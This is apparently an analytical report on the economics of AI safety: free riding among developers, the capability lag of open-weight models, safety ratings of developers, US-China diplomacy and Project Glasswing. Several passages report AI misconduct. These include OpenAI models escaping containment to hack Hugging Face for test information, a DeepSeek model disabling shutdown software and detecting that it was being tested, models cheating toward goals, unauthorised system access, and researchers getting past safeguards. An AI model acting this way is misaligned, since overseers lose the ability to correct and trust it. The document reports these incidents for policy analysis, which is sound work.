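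It also depends on the chances being independent. Developers may rely on similar methods, so one unexpected problem could cause several of them to fail. In the extreme case, the careful developers fail only when the careless one does too. The total risk is then 10%, the same as the careless developer's own chance, and only making that developer safer can reduce it. The real situation is probably between this and the independent case, which would make loss of control a weaker-link problem.

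### What this means for free riding

When the total risk is nearly the sum of the risks from each developer, each has a reason to leave safety to the others. Suppose cutting the total risk by one percentage point is worth 4 to each of the three careful developers and 1 to the careless one. The next one-point cut would cost 10 if made at a careful developer and 3 if made at the careless one. No developer would pay for its own improvement, because it would cost more than that developer gains. But a one-point cut is worth 13 to the four together, so even an improvement that costs 10 would be worthwhile for the group.

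Any careful developer would gain 1 by paying for the careless one to improve. Unlike a donor to a weakest-link good, it would not also have to match that improvement at home. But each of the three would prefer that another pay, as in Sandler's game of chicken.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, also describes restricting dangerous capabilities and securing model weights as collective-action problems of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is hard to trace back to them.

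Varian shows that legal liability should also depend on how efforts combine. When efforts add up, the law can make the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. This does not work for a weakest-link good, which needs effort from everyone, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. The law then needs to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. For AI, this suggests requiring minimum safeguards against misuse and imposing liability for loss of control. But no company could pay for a large enough disaster, so liability alone would be a weak deterrent.

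Treating safety as if it depended only on the least careful developer, when it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, can also make the leaders less careful. If the three careful developers decided that their extra effort was wasted and each let their risk rise to 10%, the total risk would rise from 13.6% to 34.4%.

Some companies' policies already take less careful rivals into account. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticises OpenAI's safety policy for considering competition in a way that could make the company more willing to deploy dangerous capabilities. It also accepts that other developers might deploy them even if OpenAI controlled all its own risks. OpenAI's precautions would still have some value in that case.

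### Whether one careless developer is enough

Anthropic argued in its safety policy of February 2026 that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. AI companies have an interest in this argument because it gives them a reason not to pause alone, but it is largely right about misuse.

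An attacker needs a model that is capable enough for the attack. Protection against an attack is therefore only as strong as the weakest safeguards among the models capable enough for it. Suppose four models have these scores.

| Model | Capability | Strength of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

An attacker who needs a capability of 6 can use A, B or C, so protection is only 2. An attacker who needs a capability of 8 can use only A or B, so protection is 8. Better safeguards on B would not help in either case. Better safeguards on C would help against the first attack, but if C's capability rose to 9 before its safeguards improved, protection against the second attack would fall from 8 to 2. The least careful developer therefore limits protection only against attacks its model can carry out, so it is important to know how far behind that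 model is in capability.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, are the best test. Their developers cannot monitor or withdraw private copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Measurements of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models come mainly from Epoch AI, a research group, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The main ones are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. "Cyber" here means skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

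| Source and date | Open-weight models | Skills | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The most capable | Overall | About 3 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable since January | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
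| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, which would make a model look better than it is. Private tests may exaggerate the lag if outside companies run the open models badly. CAISI avoided that problem with GLM-5.2 by running the model on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the results reported by the developer, the Chinese company Z.ai. It still found the model much weaker at software engineering than Z.ai had claimed.

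A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws. The best American models did so in about 20 of 41. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this result is better evidence of a danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to well-defended ones.

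The models differ more in their safeguards than in their capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did refuse most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones.

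Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web also reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to get around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers of closed models can fix such weaknesses after release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so paying for better safeguards on those copies would achieve little. A donor would have to help before release, for example by paying for tests that could persuade the developer to delay or withhold the weights.

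Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But one developer's delay protects others only if no comparable open model is available, because attackers can otherwise use the next least guarded one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers have already found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

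### Whether the leaders matter more

The leading developers reach each dangerous capability first, when nobody has experience of controlling it. Suppose only two of the four developers above can so far build a system able to escape control, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 2%. The careless developer adds no risk until it can build such a system too, and then it becomes the largest source of risk.

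The Hugging Face break-in supports giving attention to the leading developers. The OpenAI models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), they were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test. Helping lagging developers would not have prevented this. But this is only one incident, and a less careful developer might have had a similar one without noticing or announcing it.

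The least capable developer and the least careful one may be different companies. If a leading developer has the 10% chance and the others have 1% or 2%, the leader is the weak link, and it probably has enough money to pay for improvements itself.

The leaders largely decide the outcome if, before others catch up, the first very capable systems cause a disaster or make later systems much easier to control. Otherwise, a lead of about six months does little to reduce a danger that lasts for decades. The measured lags are in general ability and hacking, and a model could be close behind on both without being equally likely to escape control.

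### Whether strong defences can make up for weak developers

The lag gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time". Organisations with access to the best closed models can use it to strengthen their defences before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. On Brooks's island, this would be like building an inner wall instead of raising a neighbour's dyke.

Varian's model of an attacker and a defender shows when this works. Each side's effort cancels out the other's, and the outcome depends on how much effort costs the defender relative to what it could lose, and the attacker relative to what it could gain. If this relative cost is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to make its greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps trying.

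Cheap open-weight models help attackers. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Defenders can use cheap models too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

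Experience with the Firefox web browser supports Papadatos. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes the code for security fixes before all users receive them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Finding and repairing a flaw is best-shot work, which a leading developer can do for everyone. But publishing the repair before it reaches users may show attackers where the flaw is.

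The slowest users can therefore remain exposed however good the leaders' defences are. If attackers get a new capability six months after defenders do, an organisation that needs nine months to replace its software is vulnerable for three months. A donor might reduce that danger more by paying for the organisation's upgrade than by trying to make one AI developer safer, since attackers could use a rival's model instead.

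## Whether lagging AI developers and states lack means or willingness

Outside help is most useful to a careless developer or government that lacks the means to do better, and much less useful to one that has the means but prefers speed or distrusts its rivals.

### How the developers compare

The most detailed recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The overall score is the average of those grades, with an A counted as 4.0 and an F as 0.

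| Developer | Based in | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | Yes |
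| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No |

A safety framework sets out what a company will do if its models develop dangerous abilities. The risk assessment grade covers testing for those abilities, and the current harms grade covers safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and past incidents.

The three Chinese companies all rank below the top four, but xAI and Mistral do too, so nationality is a poor guide to which companies are careless. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) similarly reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal, regardless of where the model came from.

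The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud better grades than Meta for current harms but failed them on risk assessment. This may be partly because benchmarks measure how a model behaves, whereas the risk assessment grade depends on what a company discloses about its own testing. The institute says it has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure. It also can't verify what companies say, or judge how well they protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely publish the details.

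Some indicators don't measure safety directly. For example, the institute scores companies on whether they answered its questionnaire and whether they endorsed a 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The index also leaves out Moonshot AI and ByteDance, two of China's most important developers.

Government tests cover fewer companies but examine the models directly. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out cyberattacks. The agencies had switched off safeguards on the American models to measure their full abilities, so the test does not compare the two countries' safeguards. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

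Chinese organisations now publish critical tests too. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that took no money or special access from DeepSeek. The latest DeepSeek model did better than earlier versions in several tests. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

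An extra instruction costs almost nothing, so a lack of money doesn't explain the whole problem. But anyone who builds an agent on the model has to remember to include the instruction, and training the model to behave well without it would cost more. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

AI safety practice in China is changing quickly but unevenly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By October it was reporting that Kimi had curbed help with cyberattacks.

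### Which developers are short of money, staff or computing power

Few of the lagging developers are poor. xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Mistral is much smaller, but it raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. Z.ai has recently raised capital, and the Chinese state owns part of DeepSeek, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of China's main AI conference.

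Writing a safety framework doesn't require that much money. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers published policies from smaller developers such as Magic, a coding start-up, and Cohere, a Canadian company, so Alibaba could surely afford to write one.

Carrying out a safety framework costs more than writing one. xAI has published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company has a meaningful safety team or any procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Mistral also seems to lack interest, since the institute reports that the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. Grants for safety staff would probably achieve little at either company unless its leaders or its government first wanted the work done.

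A shortage of staff may be a more serious constraint in China. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that ByteDance's AI research team plans a department for alignment and preparedness, the first at a leading Chinese laboratory. The lack of such departments at other leading companies doesn't show that they tried to hire specialists and failed. China has expertise in testing advanced models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and elsewhere.

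The best argument that lagging developers lack means rather than willingness is that they are short of computing power. Graylin and colleagues report that Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international chips, and that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. Several people at the conference argued that American export controls therefore make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of chips will test its models less thoroughly.

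When computing power is scarce, testing does take chip time away from training and serving customers. But the people making this argument also want the controls lifted for commercial reasons. Extra chips would help safety only to the extent that the laboratory used them for that purpose. If it put 2% of any extra computing power into safety testing, a donor would have to supply 50 hours of chip time for each additional hour of testing, and the laboratory could use the other 49 to make its models more powerful. Giving money to a country that would spend little of it on disease surveillance has the same weakness.

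Graylin and colleagues also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with regulations, and that regulators have focused mostly on politically sensitive content. This gives developers little reason to test whether their models could escape control. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. DeepSeek was also missing from a second round of domestic pledges.

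The Chinese government could change this without foreign aid, and there are some signs that it might. Concordia AI reports that in September 2026 China's AI regulator raised the dangers of loss of control and of AI in biology. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The think tank also found that most coding models had too few safeguards against cyberattacks, so Chinese officials may be more willing to act on misuse than on loss of control.

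It is less clear how far the state wants its companies to keep releasing weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent. Company leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the choice was commercial and that officials had not pressed them to close their models. The committee and the companies each have an interest in their own account. Either way, a developer that gains customers or state support by publishing its weights would need a strong reason to withhold them.

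A donor would also have to persuade several companies, because attackers can switch between comparable models. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI and national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models.

### When the leaders hold back too

The leading American companies have the most money and staff, so a lack of means doesn't explain their shortcomings. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some cited what competitors might do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

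A company that wanted more safety but doubted its rivals would say this, but so could one that simply preferred speed, since nobody is likely to meet the condition soon. A better test is whether the company accepts checks that would reduce the doubt.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. The near-agreement suggests that some of their doubt is sincere. Similar checks between American and Chinese companies will probably be hard to arrange, since even these two companies, with headquarters in the same city, failed to agree.

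### States that host developers and states that use AI

Lack of money is often not the problem for governments either. The United States and China host most of the leading developers and can afford to supervise them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries some bodies have the skill to test advanced models and others have authority, but none has both. In the United States, no single institution clearly controls testing or release decisions, and the testing process that a June 2026 executive order created is voluntary.

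The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be China's most capable tester, but it also builds its own models. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand access to companies' models before release. Foreign donors can't provide that authority, because only the Chinese government can give a tester legal power over Chinese companies.

Most other states mainly use AI built by companies elsewhere. They often lack a regulator that can enforce rules, a team that can respond when an AI system causes harm, and people who can evaluate a model. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states cannot dictate the rules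 for systems from abroad, though they can still test them and turn scientific findings into policy.

Whether this makes such a state a weak link depends on the risk:

- **Loss of control during development.** A state without advanced developers adds almost nothing to this risk, however weak its regulator is.
- **Cyberattacks.** Attackers can work from a country where the police can't trace them, and can use its poorly protected computers to reach targets elsewhere.
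- **Biological attacks.** If someone used AI to help make a pathogen, the first cases could appear anywhere. The country's disease surveillance would then matter more than its AI regulator.
- **Incident reporting.** A failure that nobody notices in one country can recur in others that use the same model, although the developer may also detect it.

Data centres complicate this division. Graylin and colleagues mention allegations that Moonshot has used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If developers train powerful models there, those countries matter for loss of control even though they have no leading developers of their own. Paying for inspectors who understand what happens in a data centre might then reduce this global risk.

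### Who pays for capacity now

Most existing programmes aim to give poorer countries access to AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. In New Delhi he put the target at $3 billion, about 15% of what xAI raised in its January funding round. More than 20 states have nominated centres for a UN-supported network for AI capacity building. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese experts, proposes putting the United Nations at the centre of AI safety as well, and describes countries' unequal ability to govern AI as an obstacle to cooperation.

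Potential recipients seem to want access to AI more than safety. Organisers of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions before the event. According to Graylin and colleagues, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritised capacity building. If a fund let governments choose how to spend its money, they would probably spend much of it on using AI.

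China has its own programme. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia but no major Western democracy. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. If the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, shared these equally, each would get about seven a year. Xi also announced cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

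Chatham House describes WAICO as a counterweight to American influence over AI rules. Graylin agrees about China's motives but notes that WAICO would do much the same work as the proposed UN fund. The recipients may gain from the rivalry if each side offers more help to win support.

The New Delhi summit produced a voluntary declaration and several plans for cooperation. Malaysia described the ASEAN AI Safety Network, set up in 2025 to build national capacity and coordinate the region. Singapore promised to update its list of research priorities and work on better testing tools. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said that developing countries need help early, before they deploy AI widely, and suggested that they learn to defend against AI-driven attacks through joint exercises with large technology companies.

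Development banks could pay for this kind of work, but their main purpose is development. The Asian Development Bank financed *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which studies what would make AI systems openly available and useful to poorer countries. It recommends investing in local capacity to evaluate and audit such systems as a condition of adopting them. In a foreword, two of the bank's directors warn that full openness could increase misuse.

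The international network of AI safety institutes works most directly on safety. The United States launched it in 2024 with nine partners, and its members test models together. Kenya was the only founding member from a poorer region. China did not join, but in February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the institutes.

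| Programme | Size | Mainly pays for | Reaches leading developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN fund | $3 billion target | Access | Hardly |
| WAICO and Xi's training offer | 29 founding states, 5,000 places | Access | Not its purpose |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Southeast Asia | Safety rules and skills | Only through data centres or customers |
| Development banks | Varies by project | Access, with some safety work | Hardly |
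| Network of safety institutes | 10 founding members | Safety testing | Yes, where companies give access |

Even the institutes have limited power. The British and American agencies published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model's weights. They could warn people about its weak safeguards but not require Moonshot to fix them.

### Whether these programmes reach the weak links

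There is still a good case for helping states that mainly use AI. They are more likely to adopt safety standards they helped write and have the staff to apply. A large group of countries that all required the same tests could also influence developers who want to sell there. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies increasingly rely on revenue from foreign customers, so this pressure might work on some of the lagging developers.

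These states also need to prepare for cheaper models. Suppose a government needs three years to build a capable testing agency, and an ability becomes freely available six months after a leading company first develops it. If the government starts only when the company develops the ability, the agency will be ready two and a half years after the ability becomes freely available. Paying early might therefore achieve more than the present level of risk suggests.

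But none of this does much about the developers that could cause a global disaster in the next few years. There are perhaps one or two dozen, mostly in the United States and China, and a UN fund for training and computing power would change little about how they work. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) quotes Chinese authors who argue that only those two countries have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring about effective global rules. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, similarly said in New Delhi that the main danger was the race inside the leading companies.

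Access programmes could add to some risks, for example by spreading powerful models to organisations that can't secure them. This is a reason to fund security and incident response along with access, and to avoid counting the whole budget as spending on AI safety, but not a reason to deny poorer countries useful technology.

### What the 2026 talks could change

If doubt is one of the main reasons rich developers and states hold back, diplomacy may do more than aid. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States kept chip export controls out of the talks, although they were among China's main complaints.

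Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and create a channel for communicating about incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and China's foreign ministry had dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as fearmongering.

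An alert channel would help with incidents that one country can see before the other. But it would not give either government a reason to admit its own failures, and reporting a dangerous AI incident may expose a country's military secrets or embarrass one of its leading companies. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but that mistrust remains a serious obstacle.

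The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this. A spoken agreement does little to reassure either country if it cannot check that the other is complying.

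Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the home governments of all nine companies in the index, so the proposal is aimed at the right states. But Britain has no power to make American or Chinese companies accept inspections, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

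Independent checks may be the most promising part. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They also doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Graylin suggests starting with a shared vocabulary for incidents and tests that both sides recognise. The American and Soviet navies did something similar in 1972, when they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea even though they remained adversaries.

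The wording of an offer may affect whether China accepts it. Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress there, and thought joint work against criminals and terrorists using AI had better prospects. Burnham has built the compact around human control. That may be less of an obstacle than it seemed in July, because Xi also called in September for AI to stay under human control, but the two governments have yet to agree on how to verify it.

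## What AI safety help could be shared, and how it may change the race

Once a careless developer or a badly prepared government agrees to accept help, the donor must decide what to give. This is harder than choosing vaccines or laboratory equipment, because safety help can also make the recipient's AI more powerful (capability spillover). Some kinds of help cost almost nothing and are hard to misuse, while others could help a competitor catch up.

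### Seven kinds of help

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured the spillovers.

| Kind of help | Main cost to the donor | Capability spillover | Can the donor check its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Research that rivals get free | Varies by method | Only by testing the finished model |
| Evaluation tools | Staff time | Low for test software, higher for testing techniques | Partly, by repeating the tests |
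| Misuse filters | Attackers can study them | Low | Yes for hosted models, no for downloaded ones |
| Security assistance | Specialists' time | Low | Partly, with access to the recipient's systems |
| Computing power for testing | Chips or cloud time | High | Yes, if the donor runs the computers |
| Trained staff | Training and salaries | High | Hardly |
| Access to stronger models | Running the model and guarding against misuse | Moderate | Yes, because the donor can monitor and withdraw access |

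**Published methods** are the cheapest to share. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Other developers can copy these changes for free or ignore them. Some methods have a large spillover into capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model both safer and better at its tasks.

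**Evaluation tools** include Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which the international network of safety institutes used in a joint exercise. In 2026, researchers at the password company 1Password released FLAWED, a framework for testing AI-written software fixes. Sharing test software like this reveals little sensitive information. Techniques for getting the best performance from a model are more sensitive. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Developers who want a model that is good at hacking could also use a good test of hacking ability to measure their progress.

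**Misuse filters** scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against rules the user writes. A filter doesn't make the main model more capable, and outsiders can test the filter by sending harmful requests. But attackers with a copy of the filter can practise getting past it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run that model without the filter.

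**Security assistance** includes Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which has offered free scans to open-source projects since October 2026. Helping others protect model weights is more delicate, because the helper learns where the recipient is vulnerable. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals develop common standards instead, including ways for a third party to confirm, without seeing a company's weights, that the company protects them. Better security also keeps out the donor country's own spies, so some governments may not want to provide it.

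Donated **computing power** has the most obvious spillover, since a developer can use the chips to train stronger models. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, avoids much of this problem by giving cloud credits to safety researchers. A donor could also keep the chips and run a developer's tests itself, but few companies would send an unreleased model to a rival's computers. They might be more willing to use a jointly run computing centre.

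**Trained staff** take their skills wherever they go. China, for example, recently offered 5,000 training places, though mainly in the use of AI. The spillover from training can be large. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a major advance for the whole field. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Microsoft gained from this too, but a donor that wanted only safety could not have limited what the researchers worked on.

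The best recent example of **access to stronger models** is Project Glasswing, which is large enough to test how well help in kind works.

### What rivals can work on together

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a rival: advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere, helping the rival catch up, exposing secrets, and giving the rival a chance to do damage. They conclude that joint work on verification and shared protocols is less risky than joint work on evaluations and infrastructure.

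Verification means confirming a claim that a developer has made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. This need not reveal anything else about the model. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty similarly allowed countries to fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a rival helping to build a verification tool might hide a flaw in it that lets the rival cheat. Developing the tool in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the second danger.

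Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly contain what everyone already knows, so sharing them reveals few secrets. But they are little help to a developer that lacks the staff to follow them.

Bucknall and colleagues made these reasoned judgements in April 2025 and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. The safest topics to share may not be the ones that reduce risk most. But verification has a particular advantage, since it can help when developers or states hold back because they doubt their rivals.

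Export controls make several kinds of help harder to give. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to protect its lead in AI, so an American donor cannot simply send a Chinese laboratory the best chips for safety testing. Researchers who work with colleagues in rival countries may also have to check sanctions lists and the US Commerce Control List, which covers items such as encryption software. American export rules generally exempt published research, so a donor can post a safety method online, but may need a licence to send engineers to help a developer apply it.

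This favours simple methods that work without close contact, much as secrecy did with locks on nuclear weapons. A narrow exemption for supervised testing on chips that stay in the donor's country would give away less than exporting the chips, but the donor's government would still have to trust the supervision.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. According to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), Anthropic promised to provide $100 million in credits for using the model and donate $4 million to open-source security. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because their face value includes its usual profit.

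The first recipients were well resourced. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Introduces Project Glasswing to Identify and Eliminate Security Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, along with the non-profit Linux Foundation. Much of the world runs on their software, so fixing it could also protect users who can't defend themselves. Google competes directly with Anthropic in AI, and its inclusion suggests that companies will help rivals when they can keep control of what they share. Anthropic kept the model's weights and could withdraw access.

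Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would add about 150 organisations that met its requirements. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the company has since merged the project with another access programme into three tiers.

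The security firm VulnCheck has been much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which analyses Anthropic's public record of the flaws its own researchers have looked for in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the breakdown for 2 November.

| Status | Findings |
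|---|---|
| Not yet in the public record | 30,617 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Listed but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| **Total** | **37,966** |

Only 0.6% of all findings were marked fixed. It is fairer to count only the findings that had reached maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after open-source software. About 4% of those findings were marked fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

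Anthropic explains the gap differently. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic had already said in May that verifying, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slow part. OSS Scanner, the free scanning service, lets maintainers do the checking themselves.

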